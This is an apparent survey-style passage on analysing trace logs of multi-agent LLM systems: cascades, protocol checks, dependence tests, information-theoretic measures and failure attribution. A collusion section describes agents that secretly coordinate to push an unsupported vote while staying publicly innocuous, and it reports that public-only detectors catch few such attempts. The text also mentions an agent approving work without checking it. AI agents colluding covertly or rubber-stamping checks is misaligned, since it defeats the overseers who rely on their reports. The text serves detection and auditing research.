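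Suppose one agent proposes claim 1, a second revises it into claim 2, and a third contradicts claim 1 with claim 3. A fourth agent then revises claim 2 into claim 4, and a fifth merges claims 2, 3 and 4 into claim 5. The cascade has five claims. Its longest chain of revisions goes from claim 1 to claim 2 to claim 4, and its merge combines three claims.

In the four-agent log, events 2 and 3 are delegations, and event 7 merges B's figure with C's. D's "correct" is an endorsement, a type of event that Venkatesh and Cui's system logged but their main measures exclude. The log contains no revision or contradiction, so nobody challenged the figure of 421. The labels don't show whether 421 is wrong, because they would be the same if the figure were 412.

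Venkatesh and Cui applied their labels to about 98,000 runs with 8 to 512 agents, on tasks such as coding and planning. Most cascades were small and a few were very large, with up to 1,320 events. They describe the sizes with a truncated power law:

P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α) · e^(−x/x_c)

Here α sets how quickly larger sizes become rarer, and x_c is the size around which an exponential cutoff takes over. The estimated α for total events per cascade is 2.22. Merges made up a smaller share of events in the largest 1% of cascades than in cascades of median size (8% compared with 19%), while contradictions made up a larger share (34% compared with 21%). An observer who explains a typical cascade, or reads a small random sample of messages, may therefore miss the few cascades that contain much of the activity.

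The exact figures deserve less confidence than this general pattern. The paper says α stays between 2 and 3 across tasks and communication structures, but its detailed results range from 1.82 to 3.07. One table lists 411,300 cascades and another about 170,000. The labels are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to explain a single run. They come from fields in the system's logs, and the paper doesn't describe any check that events logged as contradictions actually contradicted anything. Without these fields, an outsider would have to read the messages to label them, and readers will disagree about whether "Are you sure about 421?" is a contradiction or a question.

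### Comparing a trace with a protocol

DIG looks for problems that would be faults in almost any group of agents. An observer who knows what steps the agents were supposed to follow can instead look for departures from those steps. One way to write the steps down is a message sequence chart, a standard notation for communication protocols. The chart shows each participant's events in order along a line, and each message as an arrow between lines.

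*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) sets three conditions for a valid chart. Every receipt must have a matching send, and the content sent must fit what the recipient expects, such as a number where it expects a number. The order of events must contain no cycle, so that no event comes before itself. Messages between any two participants must arrive in the order they were sent. A workflow corresponds to a set of allowed charts. For instance, if a planner decides whether a plan needs review, the workflow allows one chart with the reviewer and one without.

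Bollig and colleagues use this to generate a program for each agent from a workflow, and they prove that the programs can't deadlock. The proof doesn't depend on the outputs of language models, tools and people, which remain unpredictable. Their aim is to build systems, but their definitions also suggest that an observer could check a recorded trace by turning it into a chart and seeing whether the workflow allows it. The observer would first have to remove any control messages that only tell other agents which branch of the workflow to follow, as Bollig and colleagues do when they compare their programs with the original workflow. A chart only partly fixes the order of events, so the observer wouldn't need to know whether B replied before C wrote to the file.

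Suppose the protocol for the four-agent log requires A to collect both figures, send its calculation to D, receive D's verdict and then submit. The log fits this protocol, except that it doesn't record whether A received the verdict before submitting. Now suppose the protocol also requires D to look up both figures itself before replying. The log has no look-up by D, so either D skipped a required step or the look-up wasn't logged. A protocol can therefore expose the weak check that DIG's seven patterns don't detect.

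It still can't expose the wrong figure, because 421 and 412 are both numbers and a chart that requires a number accepts either. The bigger practical obstacle is getting the protocol, which is usually in the agents' prompts or code, where an outsider can't see it. An auditor could write down the steps a sound process should contain and compare the trace with them. A departure would then show that the process fell short of the auditor's standard, but not that an agent disobeyed its instructions.

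### Linking messages to the state of the task

None of these graphs records whether the task moved forward. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), a framework from some of the researchers behind DIG, logs the messages together with the state of the task before and after each step. It also specifies what each part of the task requires of the group. Time constraints may require agents to act at the same moment, and spatial constraints may require them to stand in particular places. Participation constraints cover how many agents take part and what they can do, while dependency constraints cover what must be in place first, such as a tool or an earlier result.

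In one of the two test environments, agents push weighted blocks towards a goal. A heavier block needs more agents, all next to the same side and pushing at once. If the block doesn't move, the logged positions and actions can show whether too few agents came, one stood in the wrong place or one pushed too late, which is a more specific explanation than "the agents failed to coordinate".

Results from the other environment, in which agents gather resources and make tools, show why the number of messages is a poor measure of coordination. Yang and colleagues ran teams of three GPT-5.4 agents under three arrangements, five times each. Teams without messages scored 809 on average, teams with a leader scored 267, and teams that discussed their plans in a fixed order scored 182. Scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 406 for the teams without messages. In teams of six agents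 running the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, a leader raised the mean score from 87 to 142, so teams with messages didn't always score lower.

Time the GPT-5.4 agents spent talking counted against a fixed time budget, and the teams that held discussions completed 54 steps on average, compared with 100 for the teams without messages. Their average shortfall on dependency constraints was also lower, 0.07 compared with 0.24. The discussions may have stopped agents from attempting things they weren't ready for, or the teams may have run out of time before they reached the harder resources. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that the agents ignored each other's messages.

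Much of this analysis requires the observer to know the task's rules and see its state, in addition to having an interaction trace. A platform operator might have this information, but a customer who receives only messages would not. Yang and colleagues also log each agent's current plan, including the task it intends to work on. An observer who has only the record may lack these plans, and then could not tell whether an agent that walks up to a heavy block and leaves gave up waiting for help or was only passing by.

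### What a contact claim leaves open

Each path in an interaction graph is a chain of claims that one agent's output reached another, and none of these claims shows that the receiving agent used the output. A message can arrive in an agent's buffer without reaching the model that writes the agent's replies. The agents in Venkatesh and Cui's experiments could take in 4,000 tokens at a time and write up to 1,000, so a few long contributions from other agents would fill an agent's input. If the software shortens or drops the rest, a delivery log will record contact with text that never reached the model.

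Text that does reach the model may still not influence what the model does next. D received the figures 421 and 437 and replied "correct". It might have looked up both figures, repeated the calculation, or approved the message without checking, and the log would show the same event in each case. D's reply is therefore good evidence that the request arrived, but weak evidence that D used the numbers in it.

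When nothing later in the log mentions a message, it is also unclear whether the recipient used it. If an agent drops a risky plan after being sent a warning, and the log doesn't mention the warning again, the record would be the same whether the agent acted on the warning or never read it and dropped the plan for its own reasons.

Repeated content is stronger evidence that one agent used another's output, especially if the content is unusual, like the wrong figure 421. If B had replied with the correct figure and A had repeated it to D, that would be weaker evidence, because A might have already known the figure or found it elsewhere.

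## Testing whether the agents' behaviour is dependent

Testing whether one agent's behaviour depends on another's requires repeated observations, and the four-agent log covers only one run. Suppose an observer had logs of 200 such runs, and B got the figure wrong in some of them. If A's calculation contained B's wrong figure in those runs and the correct figure in the rest, A's behaviour would vary with B's, but the observer would still have to rule out shared causes.

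This case is easy because the wrong figure is unusual. More often, agents pick the same option or act at the same time, and the observer has to work out how often unconnected agents would do the same.

### Why unconnected agents behave alike

Agents that share a prompt often start in the same way. In a follow-up to the shared-store experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues found that every paired agent with a shared store began by listing its contents. The store was empty at that point, so no agent had anything to react to, even though their behaviour looked perfectly synchronised.

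Agents can also match each other's choices by picking whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models in games without communication, and they often matched choices at least as well as people do. Some agreement comes from a simpler bias, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) therefore rotated the action labels when it tested copies of one model in games without communication.

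Agents can be dependent even if they run on different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer, an architecture or a similar size. But two models from different developers, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. So a shared mistake is weak evidence of contact between agents when there are only a few possible wrong answers.

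Agents may also share an owner. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset from the AI-agent social network Moltbook, links one account on X to 2,328 agents and no other account to more than four. Agents with the same owner may have the same instructions, and an observer who sees only their posts could mistake the resulting similarity for coordination.

### A worked comparison

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that the log records for both agents, before looking for agreement.
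2. Work out how often independent agents would agree.
3. Repeat this separately for each known shared cause, such as each type of task.
4. Compare the result with the observed agreement.
5. Raise the standard of evidence to allow for the number of pairs tested.

Suppose two agents each choose one of four options in each of 200 runs, and they choose the same option in 120. If each agent chooses option i with probability pᵢ, independent agents agree with probability Σ pᵢ². The z-score is the observed number of agreements minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation expected if the agents were independent. Independent agents would produce a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

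| Assumption about independent agents | Expected agreements | z |
|---|---|---|
| They choose all four options equally often | 50 | 11.4 |
| They choose option 1 with probability 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each | 104 | 2.3 |
| Their preference for option 1 depends on the type of task | 114.7 | 0.9 |

Most of the seemingly overwhelming evidence of dependence in the first row disappears once the observer accounts for how often both agents choose option 1. If each agent independently chooses option 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the other three options with probability 0.1, the chance that they agree is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, or an expected 104 agreements in 200 runs.

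For the third row, suppose there were 100 runs of each of two types of task. In one type, both agents choose option 1 with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.5. They are equally likely to choose each of the other three options. Independent agents would agree in 81.3% of runs of the first type and 33.3% of the second, or 114.7 runs in total. The agents' overall preferences are the same as in the second row, but there is no longer evidence of dependence.

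This doesn't prove that the agents were independent. They would have to agree in about 127 runs for z to pass 1.96, so the test would probably miss an influence that added fewer than 12 agreements.

It is safer to condition on things that were fixed before the agents could affect each other, such as the model, the prompt and the task, than on everything an observer can measure. If one agent influences another through a shared file, comparing only runs in which the file had the same contents would remove the dependence the observer wants to find.

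The expected agreement can also vary from question to question within a task type. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers would match. Agreement on a question with one tempting wrong answer then counts for less.

The threshold needs correcting for the number of pairs tested, which grows quickly with the number of agents. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 61 of them would look dependent even if all the agents acted independently. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which here gives about 0.00004, but this is strict and will miss weak links. A looser approach limits the expected share of flagged pairs that are false.

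### Shuffling tests

An observer can avoid assuming probabilities by shuffling the data to break any link between the agents and then measuring how much agreement remains. If k of N shuffles give at least as much agreement as the real data, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 200 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. An observer testing 1,225 pairs at a threshold of about 0.00004 needs at least 24,499 shuffles.

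The explanations the test can rule out depend on what the observer shuffles. To rule out a shared model, prompt and task as explanations, the observer can swap partners between runs of the same task, for example by pairing A's choice in run 12 with B's choice in run 57. B couldn't have reacted to A's choice in a different run, but both agents still have their usual habits. In the worked example, swapping partners within each type of task would give about 114.7 agreements on average. Swapping across types would give only about 104, which would wrongly make the real agents look dependent.

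There is some evidence that this works for copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models that estimated unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 across questions, depending on the data set. When the researchers measured each error against the average for its question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and +0.032, so nearly all the similarity came from the question.

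Swapping partners doesn't remove causes that vary between runs but affect every agent within a run, such as a broken search tool or that day's news. A random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, can be another such cause. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern across questions when one model's answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in one pass over a test shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An interaction trace may not record the seed or the examples.

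A shuffling test can also mislead if the data are filtered before the shuffle. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) looked for coordination in the edit log of the public wiki from the 2026 investigation. He counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a set time, then reassigned the agents' names at random to see whether the count fell. In his first version, he discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents, so shuffling the names could only lower the count. The test therefore gave p = 0.0005 (1/2,001), the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can give, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

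Murtuza corrected this by collecting pairs of edits without looking at which agents made them. Different agents made the two edits in 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, or 88.55%. This percentage was significantly lower than in the shuffles, because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page.

The corrected result doesn't show that coordination was absent. If the 606 agents had edited equally often, more than 99% of random pairs would have involved different agents, so coordination could barely have raised the figure. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power. A better test might shift each agent's editing sessions in time while keeping each session whole.

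Busy pages are another problem because almost every visitor edits them, whether or not they are working with anyone. Adding eight general pages, including one that was probably the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share of pairs with different agents to 95%.

### Measuring dependence with information theory

Counting agreements works only if the agents choose from the same options. To test whether one agent's choice of tool goes with another's choice of words, an observer can use mutual information, which measures any association between two behaviours X and Y:

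I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers every combination of behaviours, and the result, in bits, is zero if X and Y are independent. In the worked example with two types of task, the mutual information is 0.025 bits even though neither agent affects the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures the association within each value of Z and averages the results. In the example, it is zero when Z is the type of task.

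Estimates of mutual information from short traces tend to be too high, because small samples contain accidental associations. For two independent agents with four options each, the average overestimate over N runs is about 9 / (2N ln 2) bits. With 200 runs that is 0.032 bits, more than the 0.025 bits in the example. Shuffled data have about the same bias, so the observer should compare the estimate with those from shuffled data instead of with zero.

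Two related measures take time into account. Time-delayed mutual information, I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊ₗ), measures how well one agent's behaviour now predicts another's l steps later. It can be high just because both agents keep repeating themselves. Transfer entropy addresses this by asking what X adds to a prediction that already uses Y's own behaviour:

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Yₜ)

The version here uses one past step, but an observer can include more of Y's history. Hidden common causes can also produce transfer entropy, although researchers often describe it as a measure of causation. If X reads an announcement one step before Y does and both react to it, X's behaviour will predict Y's without any contact between them.

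The measure also can't detect influence on an agent whose behaviour never varies. If D replies "correct" to every request, the transfer entropy from A to D is zero. D may be approving everything without checking, or A may never have sent it a wrong calculation.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the test can fail badly when agents change over time. They used simple agents that learn by trial and error, not language models, in two games. They paired agents from separate runs, so any influence the test found between them was false. The agents all explored less as training went on. When the researchers shuffled one agent's whole history, the test reported influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

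Shuffling only within blocks of training time preserves this gradual change, and it cut the false-positive rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. The rate was still 9.80% in a version of one game with four learners. The block shuffle could also detect real influence, finding 82.5% of the artificial links of a fixed strength that the researchers added to one game and 89.0% of those added to the other. Language-model agents might cause similar false positives if they all start wrapping up as a deadline approaches.

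Messages are also difficult because the observer has to sort them into categories before calculating anything. Too few categories can hide a dependence, and too many leave too few examples of each. The categories may also miss how agents write. Murtuza first searched the wiki edits for words such as "message" and "reply" and found 33 edits that looked like communication. After reading samples, he added terms the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found 4,320. Whoever sorts one agent's messages also shouldn't see its partner's, since knowing what the partner did could influence the sorting.

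### Information that only a group carries

Sometimes two agents' behaviour predicts an outcome only when an observer considers both together. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target T into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either source provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only the first source and only the second source provide, respectively. S is synergistic information, which only the two sources together provide. For example, suppose two agents each flip a fair coin, and T is whether the coins match. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict T, but knowing both determines it. All the information about T is therefore synergistic, and testing each agent separately would not detect it.

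The data give only three equations for the four unknown parts: the information from each source (R + U₁ and R + U₂) and the total. The analyst therefore has to choose a definition of redundancy, and the amount of synergy depends on that choice.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this approach to test whether groups of agents act as more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are.

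The agents fail if they all use the same strategy. Suppose the target is 127. If every agent guesses 12, the total is 120, and if every agent then guesses 13, it is 130. To succeed, some have to stay at 12 while others move to 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only instructions for the game, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told agents to consider what the others might do. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

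Riedl first measured how much information about two agents' next guesses was available from their current guesses together but from neither alone. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy on this measure. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction to think about others. The overall figure fell to 20% with a more conservative definition of redundancy and a different correction for small samples.

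A second measure used the group's total error, V, and each agent's guess, Xₖ:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual agents' contributions does. Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups and got a highly significant result. This can happen when many groups show a weak effect, or when the shuffled data model independent agents poorly. Either way, the measure would rarely help an observer who has the log of only one group.

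Riedl repeated the test for synergy between pairs with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two, and the result depended on the comparison he used. After removing each agent's steady trend over time, he found significant synergy with the plain and persona prompts but not with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.991). When he instead removed the behaviour expected of simulated agents that only follow the feedback, he found significant synergy only in the groups told to think about others (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter, which is reasonable because it accounts for the shared feedback. Still, p = 0.025 is modest evidence when another sensible comparison gives the opposite pattern.

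The prompts differed most clearly in how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. The prediction was significant only when agents had been told to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Three agents' guesses predicted the error little better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were following the same signal rather than combining in a way that needed all three. That signal was the group feedback, which the agents' own guesses helped to produce, so the agents could influence each other without reading each other's output.

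Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The first measure gave a significant combined result for all four, but the second did so only for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.

These repeats used the same task, and Riedl acknowledges that short series make the measures hard to estimate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites the results in support of the method but doesn't rerun the experiment. An independent replication with a different task would support the method much more strongly.

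### Detecting collusion and its false alarms

Colluding agents can each behave normally when looked at alone. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers bidders whose individual bids follow the same pattern as honest bids but depend on one another. A test that uses only one bidder's history would flag these colluders no more often than honest bidders, however strongly they coordinated, so an observer has to compare bidders with each other.

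That comparison is difficult because honest bidders' bids are also correlated. Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models and accounted for every feature of each order. The unexplained parts of the bids still had a correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of one model, compared with 0.0001 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error* found almost no remaining correlation within a model, perhaps because it compared answers to exactly the same question. A model may respond to an order in ways that the order's listed features don't capture.

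The problem can be much worse in real markets. Xu and colleagues also examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false positives among honest pairs at 5%, a test would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more data didn't lower this threshold, because a longer log reduces random error but doesn't remove the correlation produced by common causes.

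*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) provides the most informative false-alarm figures for language-model agents. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, a hidden group had instructions to push through the option that the evidence didn't support. For comparison, they included agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason, and others that were told to collude but refused.

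After the vote, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it detected nothing before the vote. The best method that used only the agents' public positions before the vote caught 5% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest committees. If one committee in 100 were colluding, about 95% of the method's alarms would be false. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the colluders' option before the vote, so the public positions gave the method nothing to detect. Mohsin and Rahman's other detectors did better, but they need access to the models' internal activations.

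## Finding which agents and messages changed the outcome

When a group of agents fails, people usually want to know which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The answer is an effect claim, since it depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An observer who has only the log must infer that, while one who can replay the run can test it.

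### Judging from the log alone

To test how well language models can make this judgement, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm had assembled all the systems except Magentic-One, a general-purpose system designed by hand. Three experts read the logs and recorded which agent was most responsible for each failure, at which step it made the decisive mistake, and why. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

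Zhang and colleagues call an agent's mistake decisive if correcting it would turn a failed run into a successful one. In their notation, Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ′ is the same run with the mistake corrected, so a decisive mistake has Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they count only the earliest.

This definition describes an experiment, but the labels came from expert judgement. The definition also assumes that every action after the correction is right. Taken literally, it would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, because correcting it would also remove the later mistake that caused the failure. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes.

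The researchers then gave the logs to a language model, GPT-4o, in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

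The table gives averages over both types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log works best for naming the agent but is worse than guessing for finding the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model needs the wider context to compare agents but has difficulty picking one detail out of a long text. All three methods had close to 0% accuracy on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

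Telling the model the correct answer made it better at naming the agent with all three methods, but not always better at naming the step. In the four-agent log, for example, a model told that the answer should be 6.1% could calculate that a 2024 figure of 412 would give this result, and then identify B as the likely source of the error.

The methods were more useful across many logs than for any single one. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents most often made the decisive mistake. An outsider with a hundred logs from one system may therefore learn where it tends to fail, even if the methods misjudge many of the individual logs.

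### What newer methods reach

Several methods from 2026 improve on these results. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step with a small model that generates no text. It finds the decisive step more accurately than the language-model methods it was compared with, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. Part of the score depends on the step's position in the log, so the method may do worse on systems that tend to fail at a different stage. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks how an error spreads from agent to agent, and reports the best step accuracy in its comparison on both parts of Who&When. But every method it tested was much better at identifying the agent than the step.

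Some of the difficulty comes from missing information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from the agents' outputs alone. It introduces a new set of 220 failures that also records everything each agent received, the agents' prompts and the design of the system. A language model that could search the record and knew the correct answer to the task was tested on this set. With outputs alone, it named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record, it reached 66% and 30%. The additional information therefore helped a lot, particularly with finding the step, but the model still chose the wrong step in most cases.

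*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of communication among agents to help locate a fault. The software first works out from the messages whether a group is a chain, has a central agent, consists of equals or shares a message pool. A language model then reads the log along with a note on which failures are common in groups of that kind. The four-agent log would count as centralised because everything passes through A. The note for centralised groups points to problems with checking, which would direct attention to D.

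The method sorts failures into 14 types but doesn't identify the agent or step responsible. Liu and colleagues tested it on 851 logs, using a score that weights all types equally and equals 1 if every label is right. Providing the true communication pattern raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and a larger model's from 0.372 to 0.399. When the software inferred the pattern instead, the small model still scored 0.346.

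Much of this gain may come from information about the software framework rather than the communication pattern. The 851 logs come from three frameworks, each with only one pattern, so a note about the pattern also indicates which failures are common in that framework. In a separate set of logs with deliberately injected faults, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321, and the larger model's from 0.320 to 0.356.

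A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology looks for sequences of actions that are more common in failed runs. Duminică (2026), in *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems*, reduces every logged event to one of eight labels, such as "plan", "act" or "failed check". He then ranks short sequences, or windows, by a measure called the Ochiai coefficient:

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + s))

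Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the window, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. If a window occurs in 80 of 100 failed runs and 20 successful runs, it scores 80 / √(100 × 100) = 0.8.

The coefficient can be misleading when most runs fail. Of the 230 runs from the MetaGPT framework, 172 failed. A window that occurred in every run would score 0.86, even though it couldn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The window that Duminică ranked first scored 0.74. He avoids this problem by excluding windows that occur in more than three-quarters of runs.

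The top-ranked window for MetaGPT consisted of a request, a plan, an action and a failed check. This window occurred in 98 of the failed runs examined. A language model judged that it contained the original fault in 68.4% of those runs, compared with 15.3% for random windows from the same runs. For another framework, AG2, the figures were 63.4% and 20.9%.

These percentages are weaker evidence of causes than they may seem. The data don't record where each failure began, so the only evidence that a window contained the fault is the language model's answer. The comparison also favours the top-ranked window, because the model was always given that window's first occurrence, while the random windows could come from anywhere in the run. A request followed by a plan is likely to come early, and the original fault must come before its consequences. Random windows from equally early in the run would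 be a fairer comparison.

These methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it uses | Needs prompts? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The question, the agents' outputs and sometimes the correct answer | No | One agent and one step |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | The same, plus each agent's input and the system's design | Yes | One agent and one step |
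| Liu and colleagues | Messages, agents' roles and tool results | No | Types of failure |
| Duminică | Logs of many runs, each marked as a success or failure | No | A ranked list of windows |

None of them requires a separate record of hidden reasoning. But agents often write some of their reasoning in the outputs that developers log, and an outsider's record may not include that reasoning.

### Changing a message and running the system again

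With replay access, an observer can test a suspected cause directly. To test B's reply in the four-agent log, they would restore the system to the moment just after event 4, including the agents' memories and the shared file. They would then run it many times from there with the original reply, "421", and many times with "412". The effect of the correction is the difference between the success rates:

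Effect = P(success with "412") − P(success with "421")

The observer needs to do runs with the original reply too, because the logged run shows only one possible outcome. Given "421", A might sometimes notice that the figure looks odd and ask again. If the observer ran only the corrected version, they might credit the correction with successes that would have happened anyway.

The observer also has to decide what to hold fixed. If D can respond freely to the new figure, the test measures the whole effect of B's reply. If the observer instead plays back D's recorded "correct" in every run, the test leaves out any effect that passes through D.

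In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replay improved accuracy only slightly when the full record was already available. Average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by six more correct answers among the 220 failures. Their method reads the record to choose likely steps and then tests only those, so it can easily miss a mistake in any other step. Some of the human labels may also have been wrong, in which case a correct rerun would count against the method.

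Reruns can also produce better labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into each of many successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This shows which change came before the failure without relying on expert opinion. But if a system sometimes fails at random, one changed run isn't enough to show that the inserted error caused the failure. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves.

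### When more than one correction would have worked

Suppose the final answer is right in every rerun of the four-agent log where B replies "412", and also in every rerun where B replies "421" but D looks up both figures. Either correction would then have prevented the failure, and we can't tell from reruns which one identifies "the" cause.

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, B's reply is the decisive mistake because it came first. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if a later agent is explicitly responsible for checking the work and could still correct the mistake, the decisive step is the one where it fails to do so. D is then responsible if its job included looking up the figures, but the log doesn't show clearly whether it did. If D only had to check the arithmetic, B is still responsible.

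Some newer work accepts more than one answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable attributions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models to identify the steps that led to a failure, explain what went wrong at each and describe what the agent should have done. This approach suits the four-agent log better than a single attribution. Someone who wants to fix the system may find it more useful to know that D could have caught the mistake, because a proper check by D would also catch other mistakes by B and C.

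The effect of D's message is also different from the effect a better message would have had. If the observer deletes D's reply and A still submits 3.8%, the reply had no effect on the answer. D could still have prevented the failure by looking up the figures. Saying "D caused the error" doesn't make clear whether D's reply changed the answer or a better reply would have.

### Sharing credit among agents

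Testing a message explains one run, but an observer may also want to know how much each agent contributes to a system's success in general. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one agent at a time and measures how far the success rate falls.

Leave-one-out fails if agents can do the same job. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero credit, even though removing all three would reduce the score to zero.

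The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by considering every possible combination of agents. If N is the set of n agents and v(S) is the success rate when only the agents in group S are present, the Shapley value of agent i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i. It equals the average amount agent i adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example above, the three identical agents would each receive a third of the 14 points.

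Suppose A and C are always present in the four-agent system, so that only B and D need to share the credit. Many reruns give these invented success rates:

| Agents present besides A and C | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither B nor D | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.50 |
| D only | 0.30 |
| Both B and D | 0.80 |

If B joins first, it raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.50, a gain of 0.30. If B joins after D, it raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50. The average of these gains, 0.40, is B's Shapley value. D adds 0.10 if it joins first and 0.30 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the success rate with both agents and the rate with neither.

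Leave-one-out would give B 0.50 and D 0.30, a total of 0.80. This total counts 0.20 twice, because B and D add that amount only when both are present and leave-one-out gives each of them all of it. The Shapley value splits the 0.20 equally between them.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls the Shapley value fair because the credits add up to the total, agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, and an agent that never makes a difference receives none. These are good reasons to use it to divide up a system's average success, but they don't make it a way to explain a particular failure. In this example, B has twice D's credit even though B's mistake started the failure in the log.

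The number of combinations doubles with each added agent. Two agents have 4 combinations, 10 have 1,024, and 20 have more than a million. With 100 runs per combination, an exact calculation for 10 agents needs 102,400 runs, while leave-one-out needs only 1,100. Using fewer runs per combination makes the results less certain. For the four combinations in the example, the 95% interval for D's value would be about 0.11 to 0.29 with 100 runs each, and about 0.01 to 0.39 with 20.

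An observer can test a sample of the combinations instead of all of them. Leave-one-out may also be good enough in practice. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared it with methods that use many combinations on tasks such as planning, web research and programming. Leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well, and the other methods used 2.2 to 11.9 times the resources.

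### Agents that adapt when one is removed

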